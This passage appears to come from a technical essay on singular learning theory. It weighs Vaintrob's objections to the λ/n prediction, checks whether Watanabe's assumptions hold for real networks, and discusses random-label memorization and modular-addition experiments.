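Dmitry Vaintrob (2025) develops the objection in much more detail in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. He accepts Bayesian learning as a model of training and agrees that the theory becomes exact for any fixed network once n is large enough, but he doubts that anyone ever has that much data. In the worst case, the number of examples needed to guarantee the prediction is exponential in some power of the number of parameters. He therefore calls the argument that the theory is mathematically correct "true but boring" for realistic models.

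A very small network can show how this happens. Take a linear network with ten layers of one unit each, so that it predicts y = w₁w₂⋯w₁₀x. Suppose the true function is zero and the prior draws each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. With suitably scaled inputs, K = (w₁w₂⋯w₁₀)², and the rule from an earlier section gives λ = 1/2 and m = 10. We can also calculate the volume exactly:

V(t) = √t·(1 + L + L²/2! + … + L⁹/9!), with L = ½·log(1/t).

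Watanabe's volume law keeps only the last term, which eventually outgrows the others. At a tolerance of one in a million, the exact volume is 84% of weight space, but the last term alone gives 10%. The last term reaches half of the total only when the tolerance corresponds to about 10¹⁴ examples. Each additional layer multiplies that number of examples by about 50.

A chain of single units is an extreme case, and Vaintrob doesn't rest his argument on worst cases. He points out that theory allows exponentially large errors in many complex systems, but that these errors don't appear in practice. He wants to know for which learning problems and sample sizes a singular model of the loss describes Bayesian learning well.

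### Losses that are almost singular

Vaintrob's other general objection is that singularities are fragile. The theorems use the exact loss with infinite data. If a network only approximates its target function, as when it builds a polynomial out of sigmoid units, its loss differs slightly from the idealized loss whose singularities we can analyse. Almost any small change to a singular loss makes it quadratic in every direction, apart from the network's built-in symmetries. He therefore expects the true limit for a realistic problem to be close to that of a regular model, even where the idealized loss is highly degenerate.

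The effect is visible with one parameter. Let

K(w) = ε²w² + w⁴.

λ is 1/4 if ε is zero and 1/2 for any other ε, however small, because the quadratic term is larger than the quartic term close enough to w = 0. With ε = 0.1, the two terms are equal at w = 0.1, where K is 0.0002. At tolerances well above that, the quartic term determines the volume. The next table gives the exponent at which the volume shrinks at tolerance 1/n, and the average of n·K over the posterior, leaving out sampling noise. Estimates of λ in trained networks rely on an average of this kind, which would equal λ if the volume were an exact power of the tolerance.

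| n | Exponent of the volume | Posterior average of n·K |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 10,000 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| 100,000 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

This supports Vaintrob because the theorem's λ of 1/2 is the wrong number to use with a few thousand examples. Proving that the exact loss is regular wouldn't show how this model behaves at that scale. But the example also helps the theory's supporters, because it shows that degeneracy doesn't have to be exact to make a learner's effective complexity small. The singular model K = w⁴ is false, yet it predicts the behaviour well for n up to a few thousand, and with ε = 0.01 it would do so up to tens of millions.

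Near-singularities might matter even more in real training. *Initial Quick Thoughts on Singular Learning Theory*, a 2025 blog post, argues that the noise of stochastic gradient descent, which depends on the learning rate divided by the batch size, limits how small a difference in loss training can resolve. More data doesn't lower this limit. Directions in which the loss rises by less than the noise then act as "pseudo-singularities". In the example, an optimizer that can't resolve differences of 0.0002 would never detect the quadratic term.

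The reply depends on having one ε, or at least a clear gap between small and large values of ε. Suppose instead that a model has 1,000 parameters, each with its own ε, and that these values are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 1. The posterior average of n·K is then about 314 at n = 100, 376 at n = 10,000 and 437 at n = 1,000,000. It reaches its limit of 500 only well beyond 100 million examples. No single value of λ describes this model over any useful range of n, and the model's complexity penalty grows roughly like the square of log n.

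### Two cases where the singular prediction fails

Vaintrob gives two examples in which he thinks Bayesian learning causes this problem for the theory. One is modular addition, where a network learns to add two numbers and take the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. This is a standard task for studying grokking, in which a network starts to generalize long after it has fitted its training data. He cites a calculation for squared-error loss that uses mean-field theory, a method from physics that replaces the interactions among many units with their average effect.

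In that calculation, each hidden unit, to a first approximation, draws its incoming weights independently from one fixed distribution, and the posterior doesn't gather around any special setting of the weights. Individual units are imprecise, but their many errors mostly cancel, so the network's output is approximately right. The free energy then behaves as if every unit had a fixed number of degrees of freedom, given by an integral over the distribution of weights. Vaintrob points out that this number isn't rational, whereas λ always is, as Levine states in his version of the theorem. Vaintrob adds that, in an idealized form, the mean-field prediction holds for any n below some exponential in the number of units.

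This doesn't contradict Watanabe, because a fixed network would still reach the singular limit with enough data. But it means that an estimate of λ at ordinary n could be accurate and informative without being close to the learning coefficient of any singularity. Unlike the kernel theory of wide networks, mean-field theory also covers networks whose units change substantially during training. A commenter under *the paper that killed deep learning theory* says that kernel theory always expands around a trivial solution, while mean-field theory can expand around solutions with structure.

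In the other example, a linear network with one hidden layer has to reproduce a target matrix as a product of two matrices. The answer depends only on the target's singular values, the factors by which it stretches independent directions. The singular prediction applies if some singular values are exactly zero and n is much larger than the inverse square of the smallest nonzero one. But the singular values of weight matrices in real networks have no such gap between zero and the rest. According to Vaintrob, most of them follow a power law, with the i-th value close to i^(−α) and α around 0.3 to 0.5.

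He asked whether one could treat every value beyond some point in the list as zero and use the singular formula. He reports that this fails completely, and that even the power of n in the prediction is wrong. He leaves out the mathematics, but the spacing of the values shows the difficulty. With α = 0.4, the 100th value is 0.158 and the 101st is barely smaller. Their inverse squares are 39.8 and 40.1. To keep the 100th and drop the 101st, n would have to be far above 39.8 and far below 40.1, in units set by the noise. As n grows, more of the small values become detectable, so the rank we would have to put into the formula keeps rising.

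Vaintrob considers this example particularly damning, though he acknowledges that the few singular values that don't follow the power law might matter most, or that factorizing a matrix might be a poor model of learning in general. His evidence is therefore suggestive, and one of his two cases rests on a calculation he has only summarized. His challenge is still more specific than the general complaint about infinite data, because it identifies what a successful singular model would need, namely a clean separation between directions that matter and directions that don't.

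### Thermodynamics without the singular limit

Vaintrob is enthusiastic about much of the experimental work done under the name of singular learning theory. He thinks its measurements are sound but that people credit the wrong theory for them. Free energy, heat capacity (his name for what estimators of λ measure) and susceptibility (how a system responds to a small change in its conditions) all make sense for a Bayesian learner at any n. His examples include a study by Garrett Baker and colleagues of how trained networks respond to changes in the training distribution. He also cites his own work with Nina Panickssery on networks trained to do modular addition. They found that the estimated λ tracked the description length of the algorithm a network had learned, and differed between networks that generalized and networks that memorized.

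Exact identities support this reading. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) derives one of them directly from Bayes' rule:

Fₙ = (posterior average of n·Lₙ(w)) + (divergence of the posterior from the prior).

The right side adds a measure of fit to a measure of how far the posterior moved from the prior, and the equation requires neither a limit nor a singularity. *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning* (2025) similarly interprets ν as the curvature of the free energy with respect to inverse temperature, which corresponds to a specific heat in physics. Both thermodynamic quantities are defined at every n, but algebraic geometry gives their values only in the limit of large n.

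He compares the theory to the harmonic oscillator, an idealized spring that describes many systems near equilibrium and helps people develop good intuitions about others. He also hopes that singularities may still govern learning, if someone can find a smaller set of variables than the weights in which to look for them. If he's right, an experiment in which estimated λ tracks something useful is evidence for Bayesian thermodynamics, but not for the claim that λ/n explains why large networks generalize.

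### A test with a few hundred examples

Murfet regards the validity of an asymptotic formula as an empirical question. In a comment on Skalse's post, he said his group had been pleasantly surprised by how well the free energy formula worked at relatively low n, but he left open whether it remains useful for language models.

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that compresses six features into two hidden numbers and then reconstructs them. Each input contains only one active feature, with a strength between zero and one. The network has 12 weights, two for each feature, and 6 biases, one for each output. Each feature's two weights can be drawn as an arrow in the plane, and in the low-loss solutions these arrows form regular polygons. A hexagon represents all six features, while a pentagon leaves one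 out.

The team calculated a loss of 0.06874 and λ = 7 for the pentagon, and a loss of 0.04819 and λ = 8.5 for the hexagon. The hexagon's λ is higher by 3/2 because the hexagon fixes three more parameters, the two coordinates of the sixth arrow and its bias. The formula therefore predicts that the posterior favours the pentagon below about 600 examples and the hexagon above that. The team drew samples from the posterior for ten datasets at each n and sorted them by shape. The switch from pentagon to hexagon occurred between 600 and 700 examples.

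The agreement is impressive because the prediction used a value of λ derived on paper, but it doesn't test the two leading terms alone. Setting n times the difference in loss equal to 1.5·log n puts the switch near 445 examples, or near 1,010 if we halve the squared error as a Gaussian likelihood does. A difference of about three nats in the constant terms would move either estimate to 600. Chen and colleagues also warn against reading much into the comparison below 400 examples, where the samples become hard to classify and the formula may not describe the posterior.

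The test also does not cover the situation that makes large networks puzzling, because it used 600 examples for 18 parameters, or 33 examples per parameter. The 512-unit network would need 40 million photographs to match that ratio. Watanabe's experiment with linear networks, where measured Bayes errors came within 5% of λ/n, had 7 to 14 examples per parameter. These experiments show that the formula can work when n is small in absolute terms, but they leave open what happens when parameters outnumber examples. The superposition experiment also measured which solution the posterior concentrates on, not the error on new data. In separate runs, SGD passed through several of the same polygons, but the team never saw it go from the pentagon to the hexagon, the change for which they had checked the formula most closely. In January 2026, *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the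 Regret Landscape* still described the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models and its connection to SGD as conjectural.

Supporters also object to the label "infinite-data theory". Much of the mathematics concerns the difference between the loss on a finite sample and its average, and physicists routinely use expansions of this kind far from the limit. Some critics accept this but expect overparameterized Bayesian networks to start preferring the right functions at sample sizes where the terms the formula neglects are still larger than the differences in λ·log n. If so, λ can't be the reason for the preference, even if the formula becomes accurate later.

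### An identity that holds for every n

One part of Watanabe's framework avoids the problem entirely. The earlier relation E[Gₙ] = E[Fₙ₊₁] − E[Fₙ] − S is exact at every n. With no data the free energy is zero, so adding up the errors gives

E[G₀] + E[G₁] + … + E[Gₙ₋₁] = E[Fₙ] − n·S.

This holds for any number of parameters. The inequality behind Nagayasu and Watanabe's ReLU result bounds the right side by minus the logarithm of ∫ exp(−n·K(w))·φ(w) dw. If we keep only the settings with K below some tolerance t, we get

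average error over the first n predictions ≤ t + log(1/V(t))/n,

for any t we like. The parameter count doesn't appear. If the prior gives enough weight to settings that are right to within t, a Bayesian with that prior has a low average error, however large the network is. This answers question (i), how an overparameterized model can generalize at all, without any limit. The settings that compute the truth exactly may also have a positive probability P, as in the networks whose functions Louis's group counted. Then we can set t to zero, and the total error never exceeds log(1/P), however long the learner continues.

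The exact and asymptotic answers differ greatly for the ten-layer chain. At a million examples, the integral is about 0.8, so the total error is at most 0.22 nats. The two leading terms of the asymptotic formula, λ·log n − (m−1)·log log n, come to −16.7 nats, but a sum of errors can't be negative. The λ·log n term alone gives 6.9 nats, far more than the Bayesian's actual error, so that term can also understate how well a degenerate model learns.

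The bound has two weaknesses. First, it limits the average error over the whole sequence of examples, not the final error, although a Bayesian learner whose error falls steadily will end below its average. Second, using the bound requires an estimate of V(t) at a realistic tolerance. The bound would guarantee an average error of at most 0.1 nats on 50,000 photographs if settings that are right to within 0.05 nats made up at least a fraction e^(−2,500) of the prior. That fraction is too small to estimate by drawing random networks.

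We can still use the bound when parameters and data grow together. In the 512-unit network, suppose again that 412 units are spare. Keeping their 4,120 outgoing weights within about 1/√n of zero adds roughly 22,000 nats to the bound at n = 50,000, or 0.45 nats per image. If we add data and spare units in proportion, this per-image term grows only with log n, even though the network always has more parameters than examples. Fixing the 236,300 weights of the 100 needed units to the same precision would add about 25 nats per image, far more than the 2.3-nat loss from guessing. For the bound to be useful on photographs, the network would also have to tolerate large errors in most of those weights.

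## Whether the theorems' assumptions hold for real networks

Even with plenty of data, λ/n holds only under certain conditions. Watanabe's theorems require an analytic loss, weights confined to a bounded set, and independent examples from a single distribution. The model must also be able to express the true distribution, or else a weaker condition on the noise must hold. Recent work, including Kurumadani's upper bounds on λ and Muta and Imaizumi's bound for single networks, still relies on most of these conditions.

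Lau and colleagues point out that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary for many of the results. The formula may still hold for a network that violates a condition, but determining whether it does requires another proof or an experiment.

### Analytic losses and ReLU units

A function is analytic if it equals its own Taylor series near every point. Watanabe needs K to be analytic because he uses Hironaka's theorem, which applies to analytic functions and supplies coordinates u₁, u₂, … in which K is a product of powers. Suppose K contains uⱼ to the power 2kⱼ, and the change of coordinates multiplies volumes by a factor containing uⱼ to the power hⱼ. Watanabe's *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework* (2024) then gives λ as the smallest value of (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ). The multiplicity m is the largest number of coordinates that attain this value at the same place.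 K = a²b² is already a product of powers, with k = 1 and h = 0 for both coordinates, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2, as we found earlier by measuring the area.

The theorem can fail even when K has derivatives of every order. One example is K = e^(−1/w²), set to zero at w = 0, whose derivatives all vanish there. The values of w with K below t span a length of 2/√log(1/t), which shrinks more slowly than any positive power of t as t approaches zero. No positive λ describes this model. Its complexity penalty grows only like ½·log log n, so the learner does better than any positive λ would suggest.

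ReLU networks are not analytic because each unit has a corner. Averaging over inputs smooths the corner but doesn't remove it entirely. Suppose the true function is ReLU(x), the model is ReLU(x − b) with Gaussian noise of variance one, and x is uniform between −1 and 1. Then K is ¼(b² − ⅔b³) for positive b and ¼(b² − ⅓b³) for negative b. The third derivative jumps at b = 0, so K isn't analytic. The quadratic term still determines the volume for small t, so λ is 1/2 as usual.

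Skalse gave an example where the violation does matter, a loss of min(|x|, |y|) for two parameters x and y. This loss is zero on both axes. The origin, where the axes cross, is the most singular point, but a random walk would not spend most of its time near it. If x and y lie between −1 and 1, the points with loss below t form two thin strips along the axes. Only about 10% of the strips' area lies within 0.1 of the origin in both coordinates, however small t is. For the analytic loss x²y², the share is 18% at t = 10⁻⁴, 42% at t = 10⁻⁶ and 69% at t = 10⁻¹², and it approaches 100% as t approaches 0.

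Skalse doesn't consider the lack of analyticity a serious problem in itself, since analytic units can approximate ReLU units. He worries about combining the approximation with the limit of infinite data. Smoothing his own example shows why. The function

K = x²y² / (x² + y² + δ²)

is analytic, and outside a disc of radius δ around the origin it stays within a factor of four of the square of Skalse's loss. Inside the disc it is flatter, and this extra flatness eventually draws the posterior towards the origin. But with δ = 0.1, half of the near-optimal settings lie within δ of the origin only once the tolerance corresponds to about 10¹⁷ examples. Halving δ roughly squares that number. The theorem applies to every smoothed version, but the more faithful the approximation, the more data it takes before the theorem describes it.

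Skalse's example counts against the hope of understanding a network through a few highly singular points, but not against the network having a low λ. Every point on the axes makes the same predictions, and the square of his loss has λ = 1/2, the same as x²y², with only m differing.

A proof can also avoid assuming analyticity. Nagayasu and Watanabe's theorem on deep ReLU networks relies on two facts that involve no derivatives. Jensen's inequality gives the upper bound on the average free energy described earlier, and a ReLU unit never increases the distance between two inputs, so small errors in the weights cause only proportionally small errors in the output. However, this argument gives only an upper bound on the free energy, not its exact growth, and doesn't show where the posterior concentrates.

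### Bounded weights and the prior

Watanabe assumes that the weights lie in a compact (closed and bounded) set. Finitely many coordinate patches then cover all the solutions, so there is a smallest exponent among them. *Estimating the Number of Components in Finite Mixture Models via Variational Approximation* (2024) adds that singular models often need compactness to keep the maximum likelihood estimate from diverging, as it did in the earlier sine example.

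According to *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities* (2023), we can drop the assumption that parameters are bounded if the true parameters all lie in a bounded region, because distant parameters then contribute exponentially little. This exception doesn't cover ReLU networks, because we can keep enlarging one weight and shrinking another without changing the function. But in practice, computers store only bounded numbers, and penalties on large weights keep weights well below that limit.

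Classification is a harder case when the labels are never wrong. Suppose a model with one weight w gives the correct label a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−w)). Then K(w) = log(1 + e^(−w)), which is positive for every finite w. If we bound w, the truth is not realizable. If we don't, the volume of good settings depends on how quickly the prior falls off. With a standard normal prior, the complexity penalty grows roughly like ½·(log n)², which outgrows λ·log n for any λ. At n = 50,000 the penalty is about 47 nats, compared with about 5.4 for a regular one-parameter model. The expected error is then about 8.7/n, and the numerator rises slowly with n. The model still predicts very well even though the formula fails, with an error below 0.0002 nats.

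The prior must also have a positive density at the best settings. Watanabe notes that Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice that doesn't favour any particular parameterization, is zero at singularities and makes λ at least d/2. For example, suppose the model predicts a mean of w² and the true mean is zero. K is then proportional to w⁴, and a uniform prior gives λ = 1/4. Jeffreys' prior is proportional to |w|, which raises λ to 1/2, the value for a regular model. If we treat the distribution of a network's starting weights as its prior, a normal distribution meets the condition because its density is positive everywhere. A uniform distribution on a bounded interval meets it only if the interval contains the best settings. The choice of prior therefore matters to the theorems' results when the prior is zero at degenerate points, and degeneracy is then no advantage.

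### Realizability and relatively finite variance

If the truth isn't realizable, the theorems can still hold under a condition called relatively finite variance, which Lau and colleagues divide into two requirements. First, all the best parameter settings must give the same distribution. Second, for the log-likelihood ratio r between a best setting and any other setting, the average of r² must be at most a constant times the average of r.

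A realizable truth meets the first requirement automatically, because every best setting reproduces the truth. Watanabe (2010) derives the second in *Asymptotic Learning Curve and Renormalizable Condition in Statistical Learning Theory*, using the fact that probabilities add up to one. When a best setting reproduces the truth, the average of e^(−r) is the total probability under w, which is 1. So K, the average of r, is also the average of r + e^(−r) − 1. That expression is never negative and is close to r²/2 when r is small. If r is bounded, the expression is at least a positive constant times r², so K is at least that constant times the average of r².

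With Gaussian noise, r is not bounded, but we can calculate the average of r² directly. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) checks the hypotheses one by one for a model whose mean is a polynomial in the weights. For this model, the average of r² is exactly 2K + K². Confining the weights to a compact set keeps K bounded, so the average of r² is at most a constant times K.

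*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) notes that the theorems' integrability condition holds automatically when there are finitely many outcomes and the model gives positive probability to everything that can happen. Language models meet this condition because their vocabulary is finite and they give such probabilities by construction. *From Global to Local* (2025) lists stricter conditions, which also require zero probability for anything that cannot happen. A language model violates that requirement whenever some strings of words never occur.

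*A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) states that relatively finite variance holds if the model can represent the true distribution exactly or is regular, but may not hold otherwise. Neural networks trained on natural data are probably singular and unable to represent the true distribution exactly, so the condition may not hold for them.

The first requirement fails when two different distributions are equally close to the truth. Suppose we toss a fair coin, but the model can represent only a coin with 60% heads and one with 40% heads. Both have a divergence of 0.0204 nats from the truth. Each toss moves the difference between their log-likelihoods up or down by 0.405 with equal probability, so after n tosses the difference has mean zero and standard deviation 0.405·√n. If the model represents the 60% coin in a more degenerate region, with λ lower by 2, that coin gains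 an advantage of 2·log n, leaving out constants.

| Tosses | Typical gap due to luck (nats) | Advantage from lower λ (nats) | Chance that the posterior prefers the lower λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.1 | 9.2 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 41 | 18 | 67% |
| 1,000,000 | 405 | 28 | 53% |

More data makes λ matter less, the reverse of what the free energy formula predicts. The learning curve also changes. If we ignore the difference in λ, the Bayesian's expected error for large n is about 0.0204 − 0.08/√n nats. The error rises toward its limit as n grows, because a Bayesian who can't decide between the coins averages them, and the average is nearly fair.

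How much this matters for a large network depends on how close the network can get to the truth. For two solutions with the same small divergence K₀ from the truth, the standard deviation of the gap is at most about √(8·K₀·n). With K₀ = 0.1 nats and 50,000 images, that is 200 nats, which a difference in λ of about 18 would offset. A difference that large is quite possible for networks whose λ may be in the thousands. Two solutions that make identical predictions have no gap, even if both are wrong, so the comparison of their λ's remains valid. In the coin example, the noise easily outweighs the difference in λ only because that difference is so small.

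The second requirement can fail even when there is a single best distribution. In Watanabe's 2010 example, the data are pairs of independent standard normal numbers, and the model is a normal distribution whose mean lies on the curve (a, √(a⁴ − a² + 1)). The curve comes closest to the true mean at a = 0, and near there it follows a circle around the true mean so closely that the loss rises by only a⁴/2. That would give λ = 1/4. But moving along the curve changes the predicted mean by about a, so the log-likelihood of each example fluctuates by about a.

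At n = 1,000,000, a setting with a ≈ 0.04 has a loss that exceeds the minimum by 1/n. Its total log-likelihood ratio has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 38, so noise determines where the posterior concentrates. Watanabe found that in this case the excess error of a single draw from the posterior shrinks like n^(−2/3) instead of 1/n, so 100 times as much data reduces it about 22-fold.

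Text and photographs are unlikely to meet either condition exactly. A realizable language model would have to match the probability of every next word in everything people write, and a realizable image classifier would have to match the judgement of the people who labelled the photographs. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable it is to assume relatively finite variance for real data. Nobody seems to have tested this assumption on a large network, and testing either condition would be hard because both concern the best settings the network could reach.

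Watanabe doesn't claim that deep learning is realizable either. In his 2024 review, he assumes it isn't and applies the free energy formula to each region of parameter space separately, as in the earlier comparison of two solutions. This helps, but it uses average losses. The coin example shows that chance can outweigh a difference in λ when two regions have nearly equal losses and make different predictions.

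### Independent samples from one distribution

Independence makes random fluctuations in the log-likelihood largely cancel. If every example also comes from the same distribution, the next training example can serve as a test example, so the increase in free energy from adding it equals the generalization error.

The theorems assume independent examples, and words in a text depend on one another, but this may be less of a problem than it seems. A language model predicts each word from those before it. Suppose that some setting of the weights reproduces the true probabilities given the preceding words. If we subtract from each log-likelihood ratio its expected value given the preceding words, the remainders are uncorrelated, so their variances add up as they would for independent examples. The step in the proof that controls the noise therefore still works. A full theorem would also have to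 show that the average loss over the contexts in one long text converges as the text grows. Alternatively, we can count each document as one example, but then we have far fewer examples.

Watanabe mentions two other relaxations. His information criteria, which estimate test error from training data, require only that the outputs be independent given the inputs, whereas cross-validation requires the inputs to be independent too. He also considers exchangeable data, whose order carries no information. Such data behave like independent draws from a distribution that was itself drawn at random. The theorems then apply to that distribution, so the test data must come from it too.

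Data preparation can break independence. Filtering documents by a fixed rule changes their distribution but leaves them independent. Removing near-duplicates makes them dependent, because whether one document stays depends on the others. Leaving duplicates in also breaks independence. If every document appears exactly twice, each distinct document's likelihood is squared, which is equivalent to training on n/2 documents at inverse temperature β = 2. The earlier formula for other temperatures then gives a Bayes error of (λ + ν)/n instead of λ/n, where ν is the singular fluctuation at β = 2. For a regular model that contains the true distribution, this doubles the error. The order of the data doesn't affect a Bayesian posterior but can affect gradient descent.

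A change in the data between training and deployment is more harmful. *Estimation of prediction error with known covariate shift* (2022) lists time, location and biased sampling among the common causes. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each output given the input stays the same. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021), Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues found that Bayesian neural networks with accurate posterior sampling then generalize poorly, even worse than classical point estimates. They trace the problem to linear dependencies among the input features, which leave the posterior as wide as the prior in some directions.

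In a small linear model, the same degeneracy that lowers λ also raises the Bayesian prediction error on inputs unlike the training data. Let y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ plus noise of variance one, with x₂ always zero in training, a true w₂ of zero and a standard normal prior. Since w₂ never affects the training loss, λ is 1/2 instead of 1, and the Bayesian prediction error on the training distribution is half that of a regular model with two parameters. But the posterior for w₂ never narrows, so on a test input with x₂ = 1, the uncertainty about w₂ adds 0.10 nats of error that no amount of training data will remove. A point estimate that maximizes the posterior density sets w₂ to zero and avoids this error.

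Izmailov and colleagues propose priors that reduce this problem. If the shift is mild enough that no input is more than r times as common in deployment as in training, the deployment error is at most r times the error on the training distribution, because the divergence at each input is never negative. The deployment error is therefore at most r·λ/n wherever the error on the training distribution is λ/n. This bound doesn't cover the input above, which never occurs in training. Watanabe writes that researchers have extended the notion of generalization error to covariate shift and are still developing the corresponding criteria.

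### Which failures matter for question (i)

The answer to question (i), how an overparameterized model can generalize at all, still holds when most of these assumptions fail. The previous section's bound on the average error, t + log(1/V(t))/n, doesn't require analyticity, bounded weights or relatively finite variance. Jensen's inequality replaces the step that used relatively finite variance. If the truth is unrealizable, t has to be larger than the smallest divergence the network can achieve. The derivation also works for dependent data if we define K(w) as the divergence between the true and predicted distributions of the whole sequence, divided by n, but the bound is then useful only if the network can represent the dependence.

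Whether relatively finite variance holds for real networks is one of Murfet's open questions. The condition matters for an explanation that relies on the error falling as λ/n, because Watanabe gives an example without it in which the error falls as n^(−2/3) instead. But a large network can have a low average error even if that error doesn't fall as λ/n.

The preference for degenerate solutions is more vulnerable. When two solutions make different predictions but have nearly equal losses, the preference depends on their difference in λ being large enough to outweigh the noise. Nobody has measured both this difference and the noise for competing solutions in a large network trained on natural data. A shift in the test distribution is the only failure that no result about λ can fix by itself, because λ depends only on the inputs that occur in training.

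## Random labels, memorization and the role of the data

Networks that predict well on real photographs can also memorize the same photographs with meaningless labels. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, using the CIFAR-10 networks from the first section. They replaced every training label with a random one and trained again with the same settings.

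| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor. The networks could also fit images of pure noise. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels from 1,000 classes, without any tuning of its settings for the task. When Zhang and colleagues randomized a growing share of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted all the labels, and the test error rose steadily towards the 90% expected from guessing. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer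 and 2n + d weights can fit any labelling of n examples with d inputs each. For 50,000 images with 2,352 inputs each, that is 102,352 weights, less than a tenth of the number in the smallest network in the table.

Some bounds on the gap between training and test accuracy depend only on the architecture, the number of examples and the training method. None of these changed when the labels were randomized, so such a bound has to allow for the 90-point gap on random labels and guarantees nothing useful on real ones. Bounds based on VC dimension fail for this reason. So do bounds based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can match random labels, and on uniform stability, which limits the effect of replacing one training example whatever the labels are.

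The architecture still matters in this experiment, since Inception's test accuracy on true labels is 33 percentage points higher than the three-layer network's. In the volume account, the parameter-function map is biased toward simple functions, but the data determine whether any simple function fits, and none fits random labels. An explanation can therefore rely on the architecture's bias as long as it also takes the labels into account.

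Explanations of this kind appeal to the simplicity of the one function that training finds. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) argues that no theorem connects this kind of simplicity to generalization, whereas classical theory proves that learners restricted to a simple class of functions generalize. Singular learning theory does have a theorem, the λ/n result, but it covers a Bayesian learner with enough data, and its λ is defined for the true distribution, not for the function that training finds.

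### What is the truth when the labels are random?

λ depends on the model, the prior and the true distribution, so it can change with the labels even though the network stays the same. Which way it changes depends on what we take the true distribution to be.

Suppose each image gets a new random label every time it appears. The true distribution then gives each class a probability of one tenth, whatever the image. The 512-unit network can reproduce this distribution by using large negative biases to switch off all its hidden units for every possible image, which leaves the other weights free to vary. Only the ten output biases then affect the predictions, and they must be equal, which imposes nine conditions. λ is therefore 4.5, compared with a d/2 of 604,933. No true distribution that this network can express has a lower λ, because changing the differences between the output biases always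 changes the predictions.

Suppose that someone labelled each photograph once, at random, and kept the labels. The true function is then fixed but has no pattern, and no network of fixed size can reproduce it for an unlimited supply of photographs. The 512-unit network, for example, stores 38.7 million bits at 32 bits per weight. A random label takes 3.3 bits, so the network can hold at most about 11.7 million labels.

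If the collection consists only of the 50,000 training images, the network may be able to fit it, but λ is large. Suppose, for simplicity, that the network has to match ten target numbers per image under squared error. If small changes in the weights can adjust all 500,000 outputs independently, λ is 250,000. λ is also 250,000 for the true labels at any solution where the outputs can be adjusted this way. The true labels therefore give a lower λ only if they allow a more degenerate solution than random labels do.

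The training set used by Zhang and colleagues fits both descriptions, because each image appears once with one label. The descriptions differ in how they judge the trained network. If the truth is a fixed table of 50,000 labels, new data are just the same images again, and a network that has memorized them has learned the truth. But the puzzle of generalization concerns new photographs. For those, the fresh-label description is the useful one, and the network has overfitted badly. (With a fixed labelling of unlimited photographs, the best a network can do is also close to the constant distribution.)

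A Bayesian learner with enough new, randomly labelled photographs would not memorize their labels. If a network labels new images with 99% confidence but is right only a tenth of the time, its divergence from the true label distribution, which is the same for every image, is 3.8 nats. The free energy formula rules out such a network because of this loss, not its λ. Memorization must therefore disappear as n grows, but this doesn't explain why it happens with 50,000 images or when it stops.

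At n = 50,000, a confident memorizing network fits the labels better than the constant distribution by about 115,000 nats. But each setting of the weights can memorize only one of the 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings, so the average labelling gets at most 10⁻⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ of the prior, which is enough to cancel the better fit. Whether memorizing networks make up most of the posterior then depends on how unevenly the prior is spread across labellings and how much of it lies on nearly constant predictions. The value λ = 4.5 doesn't determine either quantity at this sample size.

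Before n is large enough for the asymptotic formulas to hold, the Bayesian average could have a low error even if every network drawn from the posterior has memorized its data. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that networks which perfectly memorize the same random labels still differ substantially on unseen inputs. If they disagree enough, their average prediction is close to one tenth for each class, which is the true probability when labels are random.

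### Addition and random tables

In *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023) estimated the learning coefficient in a small version of the random-label experiment. They trained some networks to add two numbers modulo a prime p, and others of the same design on a random commutative operation, a table of random answers in which the order of the two numbers doesn't matter. They describe the coefficient as an effective dimension, which is 2λ in the notation used here, so its growth with p is more informative than its absolute size.

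For addition, the estimated learning coefficient was close to 8p. For random tables with p up to 25, it was about 0.8p² plus or minus a constant. Training used 80% of each table, so this is roughly one unit per memorized answer. At p = 23, these formulas give 184 for addition and, without the constant, 423 for random tables. Unlike the VC dimension, the estimated coefficient depends on the labels.

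Panickssery and Vaintrob had expected the estimate for addition to be off by more than a factor of ten, but it was only twice the 4p they derived for the smallest network that solves the task. They suggest it was higher because their networks had learned several independent circuits (groups of weights that each compute the sum). At p = 53, the number of circuits varied from four to seven between runs, while the estimates stayed within about 10% of each other.

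The two sets of experiments overlap only for p between 23 and 25. The quadratic rule fitted less well for larger random tables, which Panickssery and Vaintrob attribute to networks that were too small. They also compared solutions to two different tasks, so their results don't show that a network that has learned addition has a lower λ than one that has memorized the same sums.

If memorizing sums also adds one unit of complexity per example, the generalizing solution becomes the less complex one when the training set contains more than 8p pairs. For p = 53, that is 424 of the 2,809 possible pairs, or 15%. This is an extrapolation, but it agrees with the general idea that the training data determine which solution the network learns. Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, reaches a similar conclusion without using λ. He finds that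 some distributions of training data lead only to memorizing solutions and others to generalizing ones, with a boundary region where both can exist.

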